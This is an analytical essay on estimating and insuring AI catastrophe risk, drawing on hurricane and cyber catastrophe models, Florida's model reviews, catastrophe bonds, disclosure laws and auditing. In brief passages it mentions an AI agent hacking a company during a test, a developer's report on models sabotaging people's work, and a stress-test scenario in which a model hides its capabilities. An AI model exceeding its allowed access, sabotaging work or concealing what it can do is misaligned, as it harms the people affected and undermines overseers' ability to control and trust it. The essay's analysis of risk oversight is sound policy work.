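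*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people read the insurers' public materials and recorded whether the product covered the threat, excluded it or left the matter unclear. They found something to record for 461 pairs, of which 243 were covered, 91 excluded and 127 unclear.

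The figure of 243 is an upper limit, because the researchers counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it. The proportions also depend heavily on the sample, which included 14 products designed to cover AI and only six types of older policy. Leung and colleagues add that the threats insurers offer to cover bear little relation to the problems that occur. Seven products cover model drift, a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but a companion study of 3,054 reported incidents found none caused by drift. Three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

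No product in the sample covers the combined losses when one AI supplier's failure hits many insurers' customers. It is unclear whether AIUC's policy, one from the Lloyd's insurer Apollo or ordinary cyber insurance would cover even a single customer's claim. Leung and colleagues think insurers cannot cover the combined risk at an affordable price, because the claims would arrive together and have no obvious upper limit. They say a serious failure at an AI supplier that caused widespread losses without disrupting the insurance market would count against their view.

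Most of the exposure is in older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent coverage. Trout and colleagues put the share at over 90% for AI agents. Insurers never charged for this cover, and many are now removing it. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that more than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests, though insurers with approval may still choose to cover AI. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

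Verisk, which builds catastrophe models, also publishes standard policy wording, and its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. Many insurers could therefore use the same wording to stop covering the same risks. This protects them from losses they cannot estimate, but it also gives modellers fewer cases to learn from, because a loss that no policy covers produces no claim for an insurer to investigate.

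### Six families of events, without probabilities

CyberCube, which sells models of cyber catastrophes, is one of the first vendors to extend its work to AI. Insurtech Insights' *CyberCube Launches Portfolio Manager Version 6* reports that 75% of the top 40 American and European cyber insurers use CyberCube's platform. If these insurers also buy their first model of AI catastrophes from CyberCube, AI catastrophe modelling could be highly concentrated from the start.

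Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, set out CyberCube's six families of AI events.

| Family | What goes wrong | One of CyberCube's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The design of an AI system breaks the law | Authors sued Anthropic for training on pirated books |
| Output generation failure | AI gives a person bad information | Deloitte refunded part of the fee for a report with invented citations |
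| Automated decision failure | AI acts on its own bad decision | An OpenAI agent hacked the company Hugging Face during a test |
| Physical perils | AI causes injury or damage | A Tesla using Autopilot was in a fatal crash |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI or trick it | A deepfake video call cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | An AI system fails or disappears | The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 after three days |

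Most of these examples hurt one company or a few people. The last family is the most likely to produce a catastrophe for insurers, because everyone who uses a model can lose it on the same day. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was a mild test, since few businesses could have come to depend on a model within three days.

These families correspond to the headings of the event catalogue in a hurricane model. CyberCube has not published the rest of the model, which would need a frequency for each event and a way to convert it into losses. CyberCube also provides a table of the six families against eleven types of policy, with all 66 cells left blank so that each insurer can work out what its own contracts cover. That is sensible because contracts differ, and it prevents insurers from copying one firm's answers. But they would still all be using CyberCube's list, so they could all overlook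 the same events.

Laux and colleagues admit that the data on customers is poor. An external scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for, so a company that lets an AI system draft emails may look just like one that lets it approve payments. Questionnaires help, but the answers soon go out of date.

### How far cyber models disagree

Like AI insurers now, cyber insurers began with few past catastrophes to learn from, and CyberCube warned in 2020 that cyber modellers could borrow only selectively from natural-catastrophe models. The table shows how far vendors' estimates differed when they modelled the same companies or policies.

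| Comparison | Return period | Highest estimate ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 46 US companies, 2019 | 100 years | 4.1 |
| 46 US companies, 2019 | 10,000 years | 6.7 |
| Global cyber market, 2023 | 50 years | 4.4 ($24.4bn and $5.5bn) |
| Global cyber market, 2023 | 200 years | 2.1 ($33.4bn and $15.6bn) |

For comparison, among four hurricane models' estimates for Florida homes, the highest was only 1.3 times the lowest. The 2019 figures come from RMS (2019), which took part in the exercise, and leave out one model whose results were even further from the rest. The 2023 figures come from the broker Guy Carpenter, as reported by Singh (2024) and Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* (2023).

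Some of the disagreement came from inconsistent data on revenue, which determines how much a firm loses when its computers stop. In 2019, modellers' figures for one company's yearly revenue differed at least tenfold. Modellers also disagreed about method. RMS suspected that the lowest estimate came from extrapolating past incidents, and objected that this method would make an extreme cloud outage seem impossible because none had happened. RMS was criticising a competitor, but its objection is sound and applies equally to AI.

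All three vendors in the 2023 comparison released new versions of their models within a year. Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) ran them on the same 50,000 policies. Guidewire Cyence had removed some of its most severe events as implausible, and its loss curve fell considerably. CyberCube had decided that the largest events would hit more companies, and its extreme losses rose significantly. Neither vendor had seen a catastrophe of that size, so both were revising their judgement of what could happen. Cyence also cut its estimates for smaller companies, partly because of "market feedback", which presumably included feedback from customers who would pay less if the estimates fell.

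An insurer that used only one of these models would have seen its estimated risk rise or fall depending on the vendor, without knowing that another vendor's estimate had moved the other way. This disagreement also hides a shared weakness. All three vendors build their baseline from American companies and extrapolate to other countries, so a mistake in the American data could affect every estimate.

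### Sharing data without sharing a model

Trout and colleagues want insurers to begin by pooling their records of AI incidents and near misses. Each entry would describe the AI system, its underlying model, the harm, the estimated cost and any known cause. Insurers usually guard such data because it helps them set better prices than their rivals, but Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too fast for old records to give anyone a lasting advantage. They cite a project that used malpractice claims to make anaesthesia safer, which also lowered premiums. They think governments should require companies to report severe incidents, since companies will not volunteer embarrassing near misses.

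Insurers would next track what share of agents rely on the same AI developers, cloud companies and software tools, and how agents from different companies interact. Modelling firms and universities would then write catastrophe scenarios and estimate the largest probable loss and the 100-year or 250-year loss for each.

Return periods are hard to interpret for AI. Trout and colleagues say that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. A 250-year loss can therefore describe at most the risk from this year's technology. They respond that nuclear insurers rated accident risk accurately by the 1970s despite very limited data, partly because the insurers' engineers inspected the plants. Inspection can replace some of the missing loss data, but it is better at finding careless customers than at estimating how often thousands of careful ones will fail at the same time.

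A single database would also become a shared source of error. Somebody has to decide whether AI caused a loss or was merely present, and every model fitted to the database would depend on that decision. Insurers could reduce this risk by sharing the original incident reports as well as the coded entries, and by leaving the modelling to competing teams.

### Asking every insurer about the same disaster

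The US government already makes insurers study disasters that have never happened. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying its terrorism insurance programme, in which the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Each year, Treasury officials write and publish a detailed attack scenario. Insurers estimate their losses and how much of them the government would cover, and a contractor combines and anonymises the answers. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% respond. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

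The 2026 scenario is already close to an AI disaster. Terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Trout and colleagues suggest that the Treasury could choose an attack that uses AI for a future year's scenario.

Carpenter and colleagues say the exercise would calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give little weight to implausible disasters. It could not do that in its current form, because it covers only what a disaster would cost, and setting a price also requires an estimate of how likely the disaster is.

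They also argue that including nearly all insurers makes the result more reliable. More than 700 took part in 2017, compared with 57 in a Lloyd's exercise in 2023. But each insurer reports losses on its own policies, so a mistake they all make carries through to the total. If the cloud provider took a month to recover instead of a week, every answer would be too low. Moody's is developing a tool to calculate losses for the exercise, and if most insurers buy it, the national total will largely be Moody's estimate. The Treasury could check for this by giving every insurer the same imaginary set of policies, then publishing the range of answers and which software produced them.

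### Putting probabilities on imagined disasters

The same Harvard political scientist, Daniel Carpenter, had earlier set out a fuller version, with probabilities, in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves events out of the unimagined group. Underwriters estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams then repeat the process. It is important to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, presumably because people tend to find their own scenarios convincing.

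The mathematics begins with a standard insurance model. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are their costs, the total loss is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If the cost of each catastrophe does not depend on how many occur, the average annual loss is the average number of catastrophes per year times their average cost. Suppose past AI accidents have averaged $0.2 billion a year, and scenario writers then add an attack on infrastructure that would cost $50 billion and has a 1% yearly chance, and a wider collapse that would cost $300 billion and has a 0.2% yearly chance. These add $0.5 billion and $0.6 billion, raising the estimate to $1.3 billion a year, most of which an insurer would miss by looking only at past losses.

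Carpenter and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, adding the underwriters' scenarios to the historical estimate beats relying on history alone. The result depends on the underwriters assigning reasonable probabilities. If they gave both scenarios ten times their true probability, the estimate would be $11.2 billion, which is $9.9 billion too high. The estimate from history alone was only $1.1 billion too low. In this example, adding the scenarios improves the estimate only if the underwriters' figure for them is less than twice the true one. The limit is looser if there are also disasters nobody has imagined, because an overestimate then partly makes up for the omission.

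Detailed scenarios are also hard to assign probabilities to. The 2024 terrorism exercise placed a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 in the morning, with a gentle wind from the southwest. Such detail helps insurers calculate the damage, but the chance of exactly that attack is practically zero. For the probability to be useful, the scenario has to represent a class of attacks, and someone has to decide how broad that class is. Two underwriters who imagine different classes could give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred, even if they agree about the risk of terrorism.

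The people behind these proposals also have professional ties. Open Philanthropy's action fund supported Carpenter's research, and Carlsmith wrote his six-step estimate at Open Philanthropy. *Dark Speculation* thanks Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who co-wrote Trout's report. The similarity of the ideas is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it would be if strangers had reached them separately, though these ties don't make the ideas wrong.

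### What the price of an AI catastrophe bond would reveal

If insurers will not state a probability, market prices might provide one. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI developers. Developers would pay the interest at rates set by an index based on independent safety tests, so safer companies would pay less.

The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money each year, and that investors would want an extra four to six times that amount for taking a risk they understand poorly:

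2% + 4 × 2% = 10%, and 2% + 6 × 2% = 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. The 2% is an assumption, so none of these figures is evidence about the risk.

Nobody has yet issued such a bond. Leung and colleagues think the main obstacle is choosing what would trigger a payout, because an outage or the withdrawal of a model may not correspond to insurers' losses. AI Frontiers considers court awards, measurable technical events and total industry-wide losses as possible triggers. Court awards would be accurate but slow. A technical trigger would be quicker, but the bond might pay out after a harmless event or fail to pay after a harmful one.

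Trading may not reveal what investors believe about the risk, as supporters hope it would, because the same price can fit different estimates. If a bond sells at 12%, investors might expect to lose 2% a year and want five times that on top, or expect to lose 4% and want twice that on top. Both multiples are within the range of two to five that AI Frontiers reports for past catastrophe bonds. Weak demand could mean that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed, as the proposal says, but it could equally mean that investors distrust the trigger or dislike a bond that would lose money just as their technology shares crash.

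Investors would also need someone to estimate the expected loss. If they all relied on one modelling firm, the market price would simply be that firm's estimate plus a margin. The proposed index would draw on METR and a few other testing organisations, so an error in their tests could lead investors to misprice every developer's bond in the same direction. Investors do not always follow the modeller. In 2011, hurricane bond prices hardly moved although one vendor's estimates of expected loss had doubled, but those investors could consult two rival models and a century of storm records. Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds would reveal much about AI, because developers know far more about their own systems than investors do, and because someone must assess the risk, which is costly, before a bond can be sold.

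A bond's price also does not show how bad the worst disasters could be. Investors can lose only what they put in, so holders of a $500 million bond would lose the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one. The risk of extinction would not affect the price at all, because no other investment would be worth anything after an extinction either. If the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident is 2%, a self-interested investor should accept the same interest whether the chance of extinction is zero or 1%.

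Trout and colleagues agree that nobody can insure against extinction, but they hope that insuring against smaller disasters with the same causes would encourage precautions against it. That might work, but nobody could calculate the probability of extinction from the price of that insurance alone, because they would also have to estimate how often a smaller disaster escalates to extinction. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about this kind of step.

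## Who reviews catastrophe models, and who reviews AI risk estimates

Most insurers cannot check a vendor's catastrophe model themselves, and neither can their customers, so some governments oversee the models' use. Florida sends specialists to inspect a hurricane model's code before insurers may use the model to set home insurance rates. European supervisors require each insurer to show that it understands the model it licenses. Outside checks on AI are newer and mostly cover what a system can do rather than how likely it is to cause a disaster.

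### How Florida inspects a hurricane model

Florida's legislature created its hurricane model commission in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew, partly to settle disputes between actuaries about the new models. Six of its twelve unpaid members hold public or advisory posts, such as the state's insurance consumer advocate. The state's chief financial officer appoints an insurance company actuary and four professors, in insurance finance, statistics, computing and meteorology. The governor appoints a structural engineer.

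The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) lists all five seats the chief financial officer fills as vacant. A statistician still chaired the commission in January, according to its *Commission Members* (2025). The law that governs the commission, Florida Statutes' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*, ends these five appointments when the chief financial officer's term ends, so a change of officeholder can remove most of the scientists at once. A separate team of eleven specialists inspects the models in detail, which reduces the effect of losing them, but only commission members vote.

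A model must pass all 38 of the commission's standards, which cover the storm record, the statistics, the damage functions, the insurance calculations and the software. The commission revises the standards every odd-numbered year. In 2025 it made significant changes to 31 and added three, two of which concern the modeller's use of AI.

Vendors would not reveal trade secrets at public meetings, where competitors could listen, so since 2005 Florida has let the commission discuss them in closed sessions. The inspectors also visit each company, read its code and data, and supervise test runs so that the company cannot retune the model to produce the results the inspectors hope to see. They delete any trade secrets from their computers before they leave.

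Some tests use imaginary houses. One was built in 1980 with a gable roof and no window protection, and another was built in 2007 with a hip roof, metal straps and protected windows. A sound model should predict higher losses for the older house. Reviewers can check that ordering without knowing the true loss for either house, so the test is useful where claims data are scarce. Vendors must also show how well their models reproduce the losses from past hurricanes.

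The next round has begun. Vendors had until November 1, 2026 to enter, inspections run from January to April 2027, and the commission votes by July. Acceptance then lasts until November 2029. If a vendor finds that its customers are using a model that differs from the accepted version, the response depends on how much the average annual loss changes in any ZIP code.

| Largest change | Consequence |
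|---|---|
| None | The vendor documents the difference |
| Up to 1% | The vendor has 14 days to revise the model |
| More than 1% | The commission suspends the model at once, and withdraws acceptance if the vendor has not fixed it in 60 days |

These rules restrict unannounced changes but don't limit how large a change can be. In 2011 the commission approved RMS's revised model, having also accepted the previous version. One member, Jack Nicholson, told Insurance Journal that the new model was "very sound" but would bring "a big change between last year and this year".

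The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards. It cannot do much better, since nobody knows the true 100-year loss. But a homeowner who hears that the state has found a model accurate will probably take this to mean more than it does.

### How far accepted models still differ

Three models that passed both the latest Florida review and the previous one changed by very different amounts in between. Updates to the publicly funded model raised its estimate of average annual losses across the state by 0.8%, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *FIU Professional Team Report* (2025). Updates to Karen Clark & Company's model raised its estimate by 2.1% (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2025). The estimate from Impact Forecasting, which belongs to the broker Aon, rose by 20.1% after the company recalibrated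 its damage estimates with claims from five hurricanes (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2025).

Their uncertainty ranges differ even more. *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) cites a 2017 comparison by Jessica Weinkle and Roger Pielke of five hurricane models submitted to the commission. Together, the models' 95% ranges for the 100-year loss ran from $33 billion to $192 billion. That sixfold gap is between the lowest and highest ends of the ranges, not between best estimates. In the comparison of four models for Florida homes described earlier, the best estimates differed by a factor of only 1.3.

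Flood models are newer, and Dusseau and colleagues compared seven of them with claims paid by the federal flood insurance programme. PreventionWeb's *Validation and comparison of U.S. loss estimates from catastrophe flood models*, a summary of the study, reports that the three models used to price the federal programme came within about 4% of historical losses. Karen Clark & Company's model substantially underestimated historical losses in Florida, although the commission had accepted it in November 2024.

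That result should worry the commission, but it doesn't show which model is best. A few large storms dominate flood claims, so a model could match past claims and still be wrong about the long-run average. The three closest models may also have used the same federal claims, which would make matching those claims a weak test.

### The public model and the state's blend

Florida also pays for a public hurricane model, run from Florida International University, which the commission has reviewed alongside the commercial ones since the 2006 standards. Teams from eight universities built a public flood model, which the commission accepted in 2024, Insurance Journal reported. The public models give the state expertise that does not depend on selling to insurers, although they do depend on politicians. A 2025 bill would have moved the hurricane programme to a rival university, according to Insurance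 Journal, but it was withdrawn that May.

The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, the state's own reinsurer, uses the public hurricane model. Its *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) describes how the fund blends that model with five other accepted models to price up to $17 billion of cover. The fund ranks the six models by the average annual loss they give for it, from lowest to highest, and assigns weights of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% in that order, so no vendor's model has a fixed weight.

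Suppose the six estimates are $1.0, $1.1, $1.2, $1.3, $1.4 and $1.5 billion, which gives a blend of $1.25 billion. If the highest estimate doubles to $3 billion, the blend rises by 6%, whereas a plain average would rise by 20%. One vendor's new version can therefore move the state's price only slightly. The method does not protect against all the vendors changing their estimates together, as they did in 2006, and it also reduces the influence of a vendor that has correctly spotted a danger the others missed.

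The fund's actuaries warn that the blended curve is meant only for the losses the fund covers. Above that level, small changes in the weights can have larger effects, so they also publish a curve with equal weights. They keep each model's results confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the six differ.

Private insurers have less freedom, because state law bars them from adjusting an accepted hurricane model in a rate filing. Insurance Journal reports that a 2023 law lets them average two or more accepted models. The statute governing the commission mentions averaging only for flood insurance, so the permission presumably comes from elsewhere in the insurance code.

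### Europe approves the insurer's use of a model

Solvency II, the European Union's capital rules for insurers, requires them to hold enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years. An insurer can calculate this amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with its own internal model. The insurer must show that it uses the internal model to run its business, that the statistics and calibration are sound, and that it has validated and documented the whole model. These requirements still apply if it rents part of the model from a vendor, and it must also understand the vendor's model well enough to explain its limits.

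Florida reviews each hurricane model once on behalf of all insurers. In Europe, each insurer must justify its own use of a model, even if fifty insurers license the same one. The European approach makes it harder for a board to blame its vendor. But if all fifty rely on the vendor's documents, they can repeat the same validation and miss the same fault.

Requiring approval also makes it expensive to use a second model. Dickie Whitaker of Oasis complained about this, but the European regulator rejected the complaint. The expense may matter, because insurers with different models failed together less often in the simulated insurance market. But regulators have a serious case for requiring approval. An insurer that could switch models freely would be tempted to choose whichever required the least capital, and a supervisor who discovered this only after a hurricane would be too late.

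Florida's record partly supports the regulators, because approval has not stopped new modellers from entering. Four organisations had models accepted under the 2005 standards and six under the 2023 standards. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2026) lists acceptances that run until November 2027. But three of the four models the catastrophe fund uses for its detailed rates come from the three oldest vendors.

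Approval can narrow the choice of models in less visible ways. Florida requires every hurricane model to use land-cover data consistent with one national database, which makes the models easier to compare but exposes them all to any errors in that database. Reviewers can also favour methods they know. When RMS withdrew its five-year forecast after the inspectors objected, it complained that Florida was not adapting to newer methods (PropertyCasualty360, 2007). The forecast's later record suggests that the inspectors were right to hesitate, though they might also have resisted a better new method.

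### California starts with wildfire

California began reviewing wildfire models much later. Until its rules changed at the end of 2024, home insurers had to base the catastrophe part of their rates on at least 20 years of past losses and could not use a wildfire model to project future ones. Insurers argued that this ignored the growing danger and left them charging too little. Under the new rules, the state's insurance department reviews a model before insurers rely on it, and insurers that use one must commit to selling more policies in areas with high fire risk.

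By the end of August 2025 the department had finished reviewing wildfire models from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company. Consumer advocates objected that homeowners would pay rates set by software they could not inspect. Holding closed sessions, as Florida does, would only partly address that objection, because it lets the state's reviewers, but not the public, see the trade secrets.

California has also begun planning a public wildfire model. A group led by California State Polytechnic University, Humboldt worked on a strategy, and a law passed in 2025 set up a programme to support the model's development. At the start of 2026 the public model was still a plan, but insurers could already use the commercial ones. Florida also accepted a commercial model first, about ten years before its public one. The delay matters because insurers and regulators get used to whichever models are available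 first.

### Where other industries require risk models

Touzet and colleagues compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that mature industries often make risk modelling compulsory and tie it to international standards. All five combine probability estimates with firm rules about events that must not happen.

To certify a large passenger aircraft, the manufacturer must show that a catastrophic failure of its systems is extremely improbable and that no single fault can cause one. The second requirement still protects passengers if the engineers have miscalculated the probability.

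Banks that use their own models to set capital for trading must compare the models' estimates with each day's results. If a model estimates the loss that should be exceeded on 1% of days, the bank's losses should exceed it two or three times in 250 trading days. If they exceed it ten times, regulators presume the model is wrong. A bank's model can therefore fail the test within a year, but a century could pass without an AI disaster even if a model that puts the chance at 1% a year is correct.

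For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This gives the modelling to the people who know the systems best, but it also lets them choose the scenarios, and RMS's 2008 panel showed how much that choice can affect the results. Fixed limits are also a problem when estimates are rough. If a legal limit fell between the human and simulated experts' estimates in the ransomware study, whether the developer could release its system would depend on which panel was used.

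### What AI developers must disclose

Two laws now require AI developers to assess catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can choose to meet them by following its voluntary code of practice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026.

| | EU code of practice | California's law |
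|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling | Developers model how each systemic risk could cause harm | Developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk |
| Form of the estimate | Probability and severity, in numbers or in words | No probability required |
| Who sees the results | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary | The public sees summaries, and a state agency receives assessments of internal use |
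| Outside evaluators | Expected, with exceptions | Developers disclose how far they used any |

Neither set of rules would produce figures that a reader could combine with the forecasts described earlier. California counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The threshold for a catastrophe in the 2022 forecasting tournament was about 800 million deaths.

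California's duties also apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, so the law may not require reports on many of them, even though it is aimed at the most capable systems. Hurricane regulators avoid this gap by reviewing any model that insurers want to use, regardless of what it cost to build.

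AI developers' own reports mostly describe tests. A typical report gives the system's scores on tasks related to cyberattacks, biological weapons and working without supervision, describes the safeguards, and states whether the system has crossed a threshold in the company's safety policy. Touzet and colleagues point out that these scores leave out who would attack and what they would target.

A few reports make progress by judging risk as well as ability. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work in ways that lead to catastrophe, and METR reviewed it. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. However, one reader may take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million, and no later event could show that either had misread it.

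Governments also test AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and how easily users can get past the safeguards. Their results, too, are closer to measurements of a hazard, such as a storm's wind speed, than to estimates of the damage it will cause.

### Auditors before standards

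The White House has set a faster timetable. It said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. In the meantime, they can check whether a company follows its own rules, but they will have no common basis for deciding whether the rules are good enough. Florida, by contrast, publishes its standards a year before vendors must submit their models. An audit of internal controls would also be narrower than a review of a risk estimate, because a company could follow every procedure and still be wrong about how dangerous its system is.

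Few organisations have the skills to audit a leading AI developer, so the same ones could soon be involved in most assessments of AI risk. Several forecasts rely on a chart by METR, which has also studied Anthropic from inside and reviewed its sabotage report. One misjudgement by METR could therefore affect the forecasts, the study and the review.

Suppose all six companies have the same hidden flaw, and any auditor has a 20% chance of missing it. If one auditor reviews all six, there is a 20% chance that nobody finds the flaw. With two auditors who make independent mistakes, the chance is 4%, and with six it is less than one in 10,000. But if all six auditors run the same tests, the chance could still be close to 20%, so variety in methods matters more than the number of firms.

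A single reviewer has advantages. Florida's inspectors see every vendor's code, so they can notice when one model treats a problem differently from the rest. They also answer to the state rather than to the companies they inspect, whereas an AI company that hires its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. Governments could reduce that risk by assigning and rotating auditors, and could rely less on one reviewer's judgment by occasionally having two teams with different methods examine the same company.

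### A public model of AI risk

A group of universities could build an AI risk model with government money, starting with scenarios like those SaferAI has published. If each scenario needs 20 experts for 40 hours each at $300 an hour, their time would cost $240,000 per scenario, or $2.4 million for ten. The staff who build and update the model would add to that, but a large developer spends far more on training.

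The strongest objection to a public model is that a detailed model of a biological attack could help someone carry it out. The universities could publish the structure and results but show the most dangerous steps only to cleared reviewers, much as Florida protects trade secrets. The model would then be only partly public.

If every government adopted the public model because it was free and respectable, they would all share its errors, which is the problem it was meant to prevent. Florida's fund limits this risk by treating the public model as one of six. There are not yet six comparable models of AI risk, so funders would do better to pay for two or three small ones than for one large one.

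### Independent review of the estimates

The EU's AI Office or a national institute could appoint a standing panel like Florida's, with specialists in AI, security, biology and statistics. Florida's hurricane commission accounts for only part of the state catastrophe fund's operating expenses, which total about $17 million a year. AI specialists would cost more, and the panel would need computing power for its own tests.

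Developers would worry about leaks, and a stolen AI model could do far more harm than a stolen hurricane model. Inspecting on the company's premises, as Florida does, would help. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's published report. A panel with legal access could also tell the public whether such evidence supported the conclusions.

A harder objection is that nobody knows what a good estimate of AI disaster risk looks like, so the panel would have no equivalent of the 38 standards. The panel could begin with tests that don't require knowing the right answer. For example, a stronger safeguard should not raise the estimated risk, just as a stronger roof should not raise the estimated damage. Such a panel would have questioned SaferAI's cyber models, in which access to AI lowered the expected loss in two scenarios.

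### Notice when an estimate changes

Whenever forecasters and testing groups revise a method, they could themselves run the old and new versions on the same data, publish both results, and explain why they differ. This usually takes days of work, and the AI Futures Project already does something like it for some of its updates. Funders could make this comparison a condition of their grants.

Copying Florida's limits would be a mistake. A 1% limit would have suspended METR's chart as soon as METR corrected it in March 2026. Florida's two-year cycle is also too slow. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years, and an estimate that had to wait that long for approval would be too old to be useful when it came out. AI forecasters should have to announce and explain revisions promptly, but they should not need permission to make them.

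### Disclosure of sources

Florida requires catastrophe model vendors to list the research behind their models, and named experts must sign to certify each part. Journals and funders could ask the same of anyone who publishes a probability of AI disaster, using a form that covers the borrowed steps, data and reviewers an audit would look for. The form might take a day or two to fill in for a single forecast and longer for a large survey.

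Some experts, particularly employees of AI companies, might refuse to take part if the form revealed their names. Organisers could give these experts' names only to an auditor. Readers might also use the form to dismiss an argument because of its author's friends. But they already do this based on rumours, and an accurate record would at least let them see which estimates are independent.

### A stress test without probabilities

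Under a 2022 law, Florida's commission helps choose the hurricanes for a yearly stress test of the state's insurers. The US Treasury could use its terrorism exercise to test insurers against AI disasters in a similar way. The programme that includes the exercise costs at most $7 million a year. The AI institutes could also set scenarios for developers. They might tell each company to assume that someone had stolen its best model, or that the model had been hiding what it could do. They would then ask how soon staff would notice, who could shut the model down and which customers would lose a service they depend on.

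As with the Lloyd's scenarios, the answers would not depend on estimates of probability, but they could still be wrong if all six made the same mistake about how they would respond. For example, all six might wrongly assume that they could shut a model down within an hour, and the exercise would look reassuring until somebody tried to do so. The institutes should therefore make them rehearse part of the scenario.

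Developers could object that their answers would show attackers the developers' weakest points. The Treasury can hide each insurer's answer among hundreds, but six AI companies are too few for that. The institutes would have to keep most answers secret, and the public would have to trust the institutes' summary.
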